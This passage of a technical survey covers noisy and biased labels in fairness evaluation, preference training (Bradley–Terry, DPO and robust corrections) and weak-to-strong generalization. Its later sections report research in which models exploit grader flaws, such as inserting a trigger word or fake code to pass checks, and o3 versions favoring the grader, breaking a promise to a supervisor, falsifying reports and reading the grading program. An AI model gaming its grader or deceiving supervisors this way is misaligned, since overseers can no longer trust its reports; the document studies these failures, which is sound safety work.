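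Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, objected that arrest is only a proxy for crime. If police miss more white offenders than Black ones, a score that is calibrated for arrests underestimates the risk of white defendants. They calculated what share of white defendants would have to reoffend without being caught for the COMPAS risk score to fail a standard calibration test. It could fail at 4%, depending on who those defendants were, and would fail at 7% regardless of who they were. In another test, 20 such defendants were enough to change the result if they all had the same score.

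The conclusion can also change in the other direction. A score built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. With 3% hidden reoffenders, the score might be calibrated, and with more than about 13%, it might underestimate their risk.

The smallest of these numbers come from assuming the worst case for the hidden reoffenders' scores. For simplicity, the calculations also assume that there are no false arrests and that police catch every Black reoffender. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduced the paper's bounds on error rates with a more general method and warned that unrealistic assumptions can make such an analysis dangerously misleading. The results are therefore better evidence that the fairness measurements are fragile than that COMPAS is biased in a particular direction.

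Measured true positive rates can also be wrong when label errors depend on earlier decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers records that are correct for everyone a system accepted but may be wrong for those it rejected. The measured true positive rate then equals the real one multiplied by the number of real positives and divided by the number of recorded positives. If a group has 100 real positives but only 80 in the records, a rate of 60% appears as 75%. Two groups with the same real rate can therefore appear to differ, and correcting the error requires the true labels of rejected people, which are missing.

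### An assumption that the labels cannot test

The hiring manager's labels could also all be correct, with only 50 qualified people in group B. In that case, rejecting all of group B gives the fewest errors, and requiring equal true positive rates raises the number of errors in the group from 50 to 70. The correction depends on the assumption that the two groups are equally qualified, which the learner can't test because it sees the same data either way.

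This also limits methods that look for label bias using only the data. Ceccon and colleagues propose checking whether a classifier separates positives from negatives less well in the disadvantaged group. The check responded to label flips they added, but it would give the same result for a group whose outcomes are really harder to predict. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) instead asks the user to describe how the bias arose, and notes that the best classifier is no longer identifiable if the program has to learn the strength of the bias along with the classifier.

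Evidence for the assumption has to come from elsewhere. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. This supports assuming that the two groups commit drug crimes at equal rates. For violent crimes, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests, so the same correction could introduce bias.

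## From 2022: noisy and biased preference labels for language models

Since 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, developers have commonly trained chatbots on human comparisons. A rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one, so the item is a pair of answers and the label is the rater's choice. Raters often disagree, and most pairs have no answer key. Training also depends on how strongly people prefer one answer, and noise can distort the measured strength of that preference without changing which answer is preferred.

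### From comparisons to a trained model

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assigns each answer a numerical reward r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The 12% who choose the other answer at a gap of 2 are part of the clean posterior, so they are present even without label errors.

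A reward model is a neural network that learns these rewards from labeled pairs by minimizing the logistic loss −ln σ(h), where the margin h is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its original behavior. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, a reward gap of 2 between two answers multiplies the odds of the better one over the worse one by e⁴, or about 55.

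Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(A) − r(B) = β·[ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))],

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and the original language model give an answer. DPO inserts this gap into the same logistic loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

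### How often raters disagree

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and agreement was higher on law than on the arts. People agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025). In *SocialArena* (2026), which allowed four labels, all three annotators agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected from random guessing.

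These rates do not show how many labels are wrong. If one report in each pair is definitely better and each expert independently errs 17.3% of the time, two experts agree 71.4% of the time. They would agree just as often if they made no errors and every pair had a reward gap of about 1.6. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling on the accuracy of a model trained on these labels. That ceiling is too low, because in both cases a model that always picked the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time.

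Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, looked for suspicious labels in five public datasets using software that compares each label with a trained model's prediction. It flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in three datasets, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. A flag can mean that the model was wrong rather than the label, and a rate near 50% may just show that the labels were hard to predict.

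### What random flips do to the gaps

Uniform label flips at a rate ρ below 1/2 turn a true preference probability p into (1 − 2ρ)·p + ρ, which doesn't change the favorite in any pair. But the language model's final probabilities also depend on how strongly the favorite is preferred. The next table shows the effect of 20% flips.

| True reward gap | True agreement with the favorite | Agreement after flips | Apparent gap |
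|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

If the gap shrinks from 2 to about 1, training with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 7 instead of 55. Large gaps shrink the most. However much better an answer is, at most 80% of the labels favor it, so its apparent gap can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39.

This uneven shrinking can also reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A is 4 points better than C, and B is 3 points better than C, with D halfway between B and C. If raters compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C, a learner trained on the noisy labels scores A 1.32 points above C but B 1.60 points above C. It therefore ranks B above A, and more labels don't correct this. Direct comparisons of A and B would still favor A.

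The same effect could in principle reveal the flips. If A is 2 points above B and B is 2 points above C, the noisy labels give gaps of 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C, and 1.32 for A over C. Without flips, the third gap would equal the sum of the first two, but here that sum is 1.97. This test works only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the true preferences exactly.

### Correcting DPO for a known flip rate

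Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the unbiased loss for known flip rates to comparisons. Write L(h) for the DPO loss on the label as given and L(−h) for the loss if the label were reversed. The corrected loss is

L̂(h) = [(1 − ρ)·L(h) − ρ·L(−h)] / (1 − 2ρ).

Like the general version, it equals the loss on the correct label when averaged over the flips. For the logistic loss, L(−h) = L(h) + h, so the correction simplifies to

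L̂(h) = L(h) − ρh/(1 − 2ρ).

When 20% of the labels are flipped, it subtracts h/3, so each label pushes the gap in its own direction with an extra force of 1/3. Flipped labels push it the wrong way, but correct labels outnumber them.

This extra force never fades, so if each pair has only one label and the model can fit every pair separately, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing the gaps without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by limiting the size of the weights.

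Their guarantee says that the error in the learned weights is at most of the order of

(1/(1 − 2ρ))·√(d/n),

where d is the number of weights and n the number of comparisons. Reaching the same accuracy as with clean labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. The result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the learner knows ρ, and that the original model's answers cover the relevant features well. The error vanishes only for simple models, such as a language model in which training changes just the last layer. For a full neural network, the bound has a term that does not shrink with more data.

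In one test, a small language model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which had flipped labels. A separate program scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88, and the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Conservative DPO, a popular alternative, reached 0.83. It adds the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which shrinks the gaps further. In the earlier example, the true gap of 2 would fall to 0.56.

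The flip rate is usually unknown in practice. If the learner assumes a rate ρ̂ and the noisy labels favor an answer with probability p̃, the corrected loss fits a preference probability of (p̃ − ρ̂)/(1 − 2ρ̂). For a true gap of 2 and an actual flip rate of 20%, this gives the following results:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted probability | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.30 |
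| 20% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 96% | 3.10 |
| 30% | 107% | grows without limit |

Underestimating the noise makes the gap too small, and overestimating it makes the gap too large. Once the fitted probability passes 100%, the loss has no minimum. The favorite is the same in every row, so accuracy at picking favorites is weak evidence of which rate is right. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% and chose 10% based on this kind of accuracy. The corrected model did better than ordinary DPO on this data too, but that doesn't establish that 10% of the labels were wrong.

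### Flips that depend on the pair

Raters probably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore let each pair have its own flip rate ρ(x). They estimate it from three properties of the two answers: their length, how improbable the language model finds their wording, and the rewards that the model implies for them. The method then applies forward correction, with the loss

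−ln[(1 − ρ(x))·p + ρ(x)·(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the language model assigns to the given label being the true preference. If ρ(x) is above 1/2, training treats the label as evidence for the opposite preference.

The training alternates between improving the flip estimates and improving the language model. Xu and colleagues prove that the corrected loss leads to the same solution as clean data if the flip rates are accurate. They also prove that the flip estimates converge quickly if the language model already predicts the true preferences. Because each proof assumes that either the flip rates or the model is already accurate, neither shows that the training works when both start out inaccurate.

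To test the method, Xu and colleagues artificially flipped labels in public datasets. They computed a score from each pair's properties and flipped the label on every pair whose score exceeded a threshold, so the labels on those pairs were almost always wrong. The next table gives the percentage of correct favorites on unflipped test pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Model | Flipped labels | DPO | Correction with one flip rate | Correction for each pair |
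|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | none added | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 73.9 | 74.0 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0 | 64.0 | 78.9 |

At a 40% flip rate, correcting every pair with the same rate did worse than not correcting. The pair-dependent method lost little accuracy, presumably because the language model could learn the true preferences from the unaffected pairs and apply them to the rest. This works only if people's true preferences follow the same pattern in both groups. If their true preferences are different for long answers, the method could treat that difference as noise and reverse those preferences.

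The artificial flips also came from the same family of formulas that the method uses to estimate them, although Xu and colleagues made the test harder by giving the estimator only length. On UltraFeedback's original labels, the method identified the preferred answer more often, but the answers it generated were no better than DPO's. They won 66.9% of comparisons with the starting model's answers, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

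The method can't represent a simple preference for long answers either. Its flip rate depends on the average length and the difference in length, but not on which answer is longer. A rater who favors long answers makes errors only when the shorter answer is better.

### Automatic graders and the strength of the training signal

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the rater with an automatic grader. As in the earlier example of automatic checkers, the grader's errors scale the training signal by

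J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋,

where ρ₊ is the share of correct answers it rejects and ρ₋ the share of wrong answers it accepts.

According to *Checking the Checkers*, a rule-based grader on one set of mathematics problems rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model grading the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

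Besides subtracting the average reward, the training method GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* shows that the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is then

J / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of answers that get a reward. Take the earlier checker with error rates of 30% and 10%. When half of the model's answers are correct, the advantage is 1.22, compared with 2.00 for a perfect grader. When 95% are correct, it is 1.28, compared with 4.59. The noise therefore costs more as the model improves.

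In this theory, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero whenever J is positive. After t training steps, the share is proportional to 1/t² with a perfect grader, but only to 1/t if the grader rejects some correct answers. The paper's rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 doubles the computing needed is therefore too optimistic for the last stage of training.

Experiments with random errors partly support the theory. In *Checking the Checkers*, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on mathematics while the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. But a different model collapsed at 30% reversals, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In programming experiments with J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were wrongly rejected answers and 14.6% when most were wrongly accepted ones,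 so J alone does not determine the result in a limited training run.

Real test suites can also accept incorrect programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training on such suites did not increase the share of these programs in any of three model families, which is consistent with the theory's prediction for a positive J. In two of the families, however, the share stayed flat instead of declining.

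### When a model learns to exploit the grader

A model can change a grader's error rate by changing its own answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the true answer. They added different errors to an accurate grader and used it to train two small models.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true when the grader rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers lowered final accuracy more. When the grader passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", *Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the accurate grader. When the grader instead passed every answer containing "python", final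 accuracy was 0.6%.

The models did more than insert the trigger word into their usual answers. With "Certainly", they mostly kept doing the arithmetic correctly, but training rewarded improvement less once every answer passed. With "python", they wrote what looked like computer code and made up its output.

This can happen even if the trigger is rare at first. Suppose careful arithmetic gives the right answer 60% of the time, while fake code never does but always passes the check. The average reward is then 0.6 for careful arithmetic and 1 for fake code, so training favors fake code. If the trigger worked only half the time, the average reward for fake code would be 0.5, and training would favor careful arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the models did not exploit an unreliable trigger like this.

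At the start of training, the "python" trigger is rare, so the grader accepts few wrong answers and J is close to 1. Once every answer contains the word, the grader accepts everything and J is zero. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* allows the error rates to change and gives the direction of learning at each moment, but we can't predict where training will end from an error rate measured before it starts. Egashira and colleagues also found that errors on one side of the correct answer could cause a collapse, while errors on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the two-sided grader had the higher error rate.

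The same thing happens with graders that nobody deliberately altered. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained against a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with a standard opening. Eventually, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

### A bias that fits the labels perfectly

Human raters can have exploitable habits too. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, reward models often give more weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user than to its factual correctness. The paper attributes much of this to raters who can't judge the answers accurately.

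Suppose each answer has a true reward r, but raters also give it a bonus b for length or flattery. The probability that they choose A over B is

σ([r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward r + b. The gaps still add up, so the labels show none of the inconsistencies that random flips produce. More labels only make the estimate of r + b more precise, and the labels would be the same if people truly valued length.

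For example, suppose a short, correct answer has a true reward of 2 and a padded one has a true reward of 1. Without bias, 73% of raters would choose the short answer. If the padded answer gets a length bonus of 1.5, only 38% do. With β = 0.5, training on these biased preferences multiplies the odds of the padded answer by 2.7, whereas training on the true rewards would multiply the odds of the short one by 7.4. Correcting for random flips does not help, because it does not change which answer is favored in each pair.

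Pan and colleagues train a reward model without the labels that conflict with those of similar texts. This can remove scattered errors, but if most raters favor padded text, it may remove the labels of the few who don't.

An experiment could pad answers without adding content and measure how much raters reward the padding, but someone would still have to decide whether that reward is a mistake or a real preference.

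Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general argument in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of someone's behavior into a reward, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into choices. For any reward, some planner produces exactly the observed behavior. The choices in the padding example fit at least three explanations:

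- The raters want r + b and choose accordingly.
- They want r, but length misleads them.
- They want the opposite of r + b and systematically choose against their own wishes.

The third explanation is absurd, but no choice the raters make can refute it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations of the behavior are about as simple as possible. A learner therefore needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, which it can't get from their choices alone.

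### Modeling what raters believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what raters believe they are seeing. They cite an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the raters approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand had grasped it. A learner with an accurate model of the raters' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

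In their model, a rater cares about a set of features, each with a weight. The true value of a behavior is the weighted sum of its actual features. The rating is the same sum, but with the features the rater believes are present. The learner knows the actual features, the believed features and the ratings, and has to find the weights.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented ratings, a rater evaluates computer code and cares whether it is valid, simple and free of security vulnerabilities.

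| Code | Actual features | What the rater believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | valid, vulnerable | valid | 4 |
| Second program | valid, simple | valid, simple | 5 |
| Third program | valid, vulnerable | valid, vulnerable | −6 |

The learner can infer from the first two ratings that validity is worth 4 and simplicity 1. It cannot infer the weight of a vulnerability, because the rater has not yet noticed one. A weight of +10 would fit as well as −10, so the learner could end up rewarding insecure code. The third rating implies that the weight is −10, since 4 plus the weight must equal −6. The first program is therefore worth −6, although the rater gave it a 4 and still has not noticed its vulnerability.

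Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The ratings determine the true value of every behavior if the actual features of each behavior are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater has believed to be present. Otherwise, some changes to the weights would affect true values without affecting any rating, so some true values remain ambiguous. Prior knowledge about the weights can reduce this ambiguity. For example, if the learner knows that two weights are always opposite, it needs to learn only one of them.

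The result requires the learner to know which features the rater cares about, how strongly each behavior has them, and what the rater believes in each case. The main theory also assumes exact numerical ratings instead of noisy choices between two answers.

Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by showing that the learner can use a substitute for the true belief model. The substitute must be able to reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true model allows, and the ratings must leave no ambiguity under it. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, because researchers have found linear translations from such features to human concepts. They have not tested this proposal in an experiment.

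Whether the learner should subtract the length bonus depends on the belief model. It should if raters value thoroughness and mistake padding for it, but not if they recognize the padding and like it. Both belief models can fit the same ratings, so choosing between them requires other evidence. A developer could, for instance, ask raters which facts a long answer contains and check their replies against the text.

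## From 2023: whether a model can learn more than its supervisors know

Rolnick and colleagues showed that deep networks can learn to recognize digits from data in which random labels far outnumber correct ones. By analogy, a language model trained on human ratings should lose little from the raters' mistakes. The standard reply is a 2022 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A learner that predicts their ratings perfectly must also predict the mistakes, and a system that searches for highly rated actions will find some that raters approve only by mistake. Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful enough system of this kind would kill its raters. That conclusion starts from a claim about what a model learns, but it involves much more than label noise.

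Paul Christiano had described the two possibilities in 2015 with a pair of programs that label videos. The first predicts which label a person would choose, and the second works out what the video shows. They agree on ordinary videos. But if a video contains only text offering the viewer $100 for the label "apple", the first program might answer "apple".

Optimists point out that language models get most of their abilities from predicting text. Training on ratings then adjusts the models slightly, with a penalty for changing them too much. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened this penalty in a 2020 experiment on summaries, people at first liked the summaries more and then less, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Pessimists answer that internet text contains a great deal about how people can be fooled, so training on it first makes raters' mistakes easier to exploit. The two sides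 disagree about which rule a model learns more easily, which experiments can partly answer.

### Small models as supervisors of large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the question at OpenAI by putting small language models in the place of human raters. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
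2. Train a larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best accuracy it could have reached.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

In a side experiment with photographs, for example, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and that copy, or 41.5%, whereas a student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none.

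The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | a confidence term in the loss |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
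| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | about 10%, almost never over 20% | further training without labels |

The confidence term rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The preference task matters most for the dispute because it is the task reward models perform. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), a co-author of the study, took the poor result as some evidence that training on ordinary human ratings will stop working well once models are more capable than their raters. Leike added that people differ from small models, so this is an argument by analogy.

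The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. The student could not have been memorizing individual labels, so it must have been learning a pattern in the errors. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the moment of highest true accuracy, which can only be found with correct labels, recovered 10 points more of the gap than stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked.

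Larger students, however, agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did. If greater ability mainly made a model better at predicting its supervisor, one would expect them to agree more often. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this result. Future models will probably have detailed knowledge of how people behave, whereas their students may have had no features suited to imitating a small language model. The students' original training data also included many good human answers, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. The photograph experiment avoids this second problem because its students learned their features from unlabeled images.

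### When the errors are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. In one test, the student was a linear classifier on features from a language model, and each supervisor used only some of those features. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it did hardly better than the one that trained it. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors came from random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random flips to the labels of one of these supervisors, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy was roughly what the supervisor's had been before the flips.

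On the language benchmarks, the same number of correct labels were flipped in different ways, for example at random or on the longest questions. Student models learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, every question included an added sentence that stated the weak supervisor's answer and asked for the student's opinion, which made copying the supervisor trivial. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

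These tests support Yudkowsky's premise that regular errors are far more harmful than random ones. They also show that a regular error harms the student only if the student can represent it and learn it easily. Whether human errors meet these conditions depends on the model as well as the humans.

### A guarantee based on disagreement

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved a theorem about when a student must outperform its supervisor. The theorem applies to numerical predictions, with error measured as the average squared difference.

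Suppose a teacher grades handwritten essays. Each essay is clear or muddled, long or short, and neat or messy. We code each property as +1 or −1, and assume that both values are equally common and the properties are independent. The true score depends only on clarity, but the teacher also likes length and neat handwriting:

- True score: 2 × clear
- Teacher's score: 2 × clear + long + neat

The teacher's average squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. A student model learns from the teacher's scores but sees only the typed text, not the handwriting. The rule that fits the scores best is 2 × clear + long, which keeps the teacher's length bias but not its handwriting bias. The student's average squared disagreement with the teacher is 1, and its true error is also 1.

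In general, Charikar and colleagues prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

The theorem requires the student's class of rules to contain the true rule and to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two rules in the class is also in the class. Linear rules on fixed features form a convex class. The student must also find the rule in its class that is closest to the supervisor's labels.

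The proof treats rules as points in space. The student's rule is the closest one in its class to the supervisor's. Because the class is convex, a small step from the student's rule toward the truth stays in the class, so it can't end closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student's rule between the directions to the truth and to the supervisor is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from student to supervisor and from student to truth, which is the theorem.

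If the student is given scans of the essays instead of typed text, it can reproduce the teacher's scores exactly. The disagreement is then zero, so the guaranteed improvement disappears. The more capable student does worse here, with an error of 2 instead of 1. The teacher's random mistakes, however, act like a property that no student can detect, so any student with enough essays averages them out.

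Charikar and colleagues prove the same bound, with extra terms, for finite data and a class that comes only within ε of the truth. One term is proportional to √ε, and the others shrink as the inverse fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, and so to classification. It also replaces the convex class with mixtures of k models from a class that need not be convex. This adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

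### Disagreement can also mean that the student is wrong

The student's disagreement with its teacher can be measured without any true labels, but it doesn't reliably predict the improvement when the truth is outside the student's class, because the theorem doesn't apply there. Suppose handwriting does count, and the true score is 2 × clear + neat. The teacher gives the same scores as before, so the student learns the same rule and disagrees with the teacher by the same amount. But the teacher's error is now 1 and the student's is 2, so the student is less accurate than its teacher.

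Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop the assumption that the student can represent the truth and allow several supervisors. They assume instead that the learning procedure is linear in the labels. For the simplest such student, which finds the best fit in a fixed set of linear rules,

improvement = (part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent) − (part of the truth that it can't represent),

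with each part measured by its average square. In the essay example this gives 1 − 0 = 1 if handwriting is irrelevant and 0 − 1 = −1 if it counts.

A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a teacher. If handwriting is irrelevant, a student that reads typed text learns more from a teacher with a large handwriting bias than from one with a small length bias. In an example by Li and Cai, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. They also cite 2025 experiments by Goel and colleagues, in which the student's gains depended on how well the student and supervisor complemented each other, not just on the supervisor's accuracy.

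Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabeled items are not enough to determine whether training will help. They construct two cases that look identical without true labels, and show that any method without those labels is wrong about this at least half the time in one of the cases. A few correct labels can be enough. To choose how much to trust each of m supervisors, the learner has to determine at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has. The proofs do not cover training a whole neural network, where the effect of combining labels is not linear.

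### Many cheap labels or a few correct ones

A developer who can buy correct labels can combine them with cheaper, weak ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents. Their weak labels came from a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on weak labels and then on correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

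| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the budget is very small, the student needs many labels, and weak ones are good enough to improve it. Once it has learned most of what it can from weak labels, correct labels are worth their price. At $1,025, 30% of the labels were weak, and they accounted for only about 4% of the spending.

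Larger students needed fewer labels of any kind. On a test of general knowledge, a model with 70 billion parameters reached most of its potential with a few hundred correct labels, and GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten. Ten labels are too few to teach a model law or medicine, so the model presumably learns from them which parts of its existing knowledge to use for the task. Mallen and Belrose note that current benchmarks resemble the text that models learn from, so less familiar abilities may be harder to bring out.

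They also found that the confidence term of Burns and colleagues didn't help, in line with the earlier results for smaller models and a follow-up study from 2024. The term's large gains in 2023 may therefore depend on the student being far larger than the supervisor.

### Learning the grader instead of the task

A model can learn the wrong rule even if every label is correct. If a grader always rewards the intended behavior, "do what the developer wants" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same actions, so more labels of the same kind do not distinguish them.

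Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and the users prefer another; in the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The difference between the copies' behavior shows whose preferences the model follows. The documents had to cover both the grader and the users, because a model that wanted to please users might otherwise infer that they share the grader's preferences.

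As a check, they applied the method to three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four comparisons.

They then tested four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more over users, developers and an invented EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on more realistic ones.

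In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 points. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

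This is direct evidence that training can produce something like the first of Christiano's two programs. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's argument about human error, because the models were given documents describing what the grader rewarded, while a model that exploits raters' mistakes has to discover them itself. Some versions of o3 looked for information about the grader without being told to. In tests designed to reveal this behavior, they searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts.

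### Whether flawed supervision always sets a floor

In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) claims to prove that if human labels do not fully reveal the truth, a model that depends on them has a positive excess risk that no amount of data or computing can remove.

The main theorem assumes what it is meant to prove. γ is the smallest excess risk among the classifiers that best fit the human labels, and the theorem assumes that γ is positive. It then concludes that a learner that converges to one of these classifiers has an excess risk of at least γ. This is true, but the difficult question is when γ is positive.

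Losing information about the true labels isn't enough to make the error floor positive. Suppose two classes are equally common and 20% of labels flip at random. Each label then carries 0.28 bits of information about the true class instead of 1. One of the paper's supporting theorems converts this loss into an error floor of 20%, but Angluin and Laird proved that a learner can get arbitrarily close to zero error under such noise. The theorem doesn't account for the items themselves. A classifier sees the item when it answers, and it has learned from the labels of many similar items.

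Bias doesn't always create a floor either, although another supporting theorem states that any bias that differs between answers leads to a worse choice. Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 and a padded one is worth 1, and raters add a bonus of 1 to the correct answer only. The bias differs between the answers, but the correct one still scores higher, by 3 to 1. A floor does arise when two possible truths produce the same labels. The paper proves a version of this, but Zhu and colleagues' lower bound for item-dependent noise already covers such cases.

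The experiments do not make up for the flaws in the argument. Reward models trained on human preferences picked the preferred answer in only 40% to 44% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. That suggests a fault in the training or the test. The test labels were also human preferences, so they couldn't measure distance from an independent truth. On mathematics problems, the score combined the reward model with an additional signal, but this signal was the answer key, so accuracy rose from 69.6% to 100% as the score relied more on it and less on the reward model.

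### Training that seeks out the raters' mistakes

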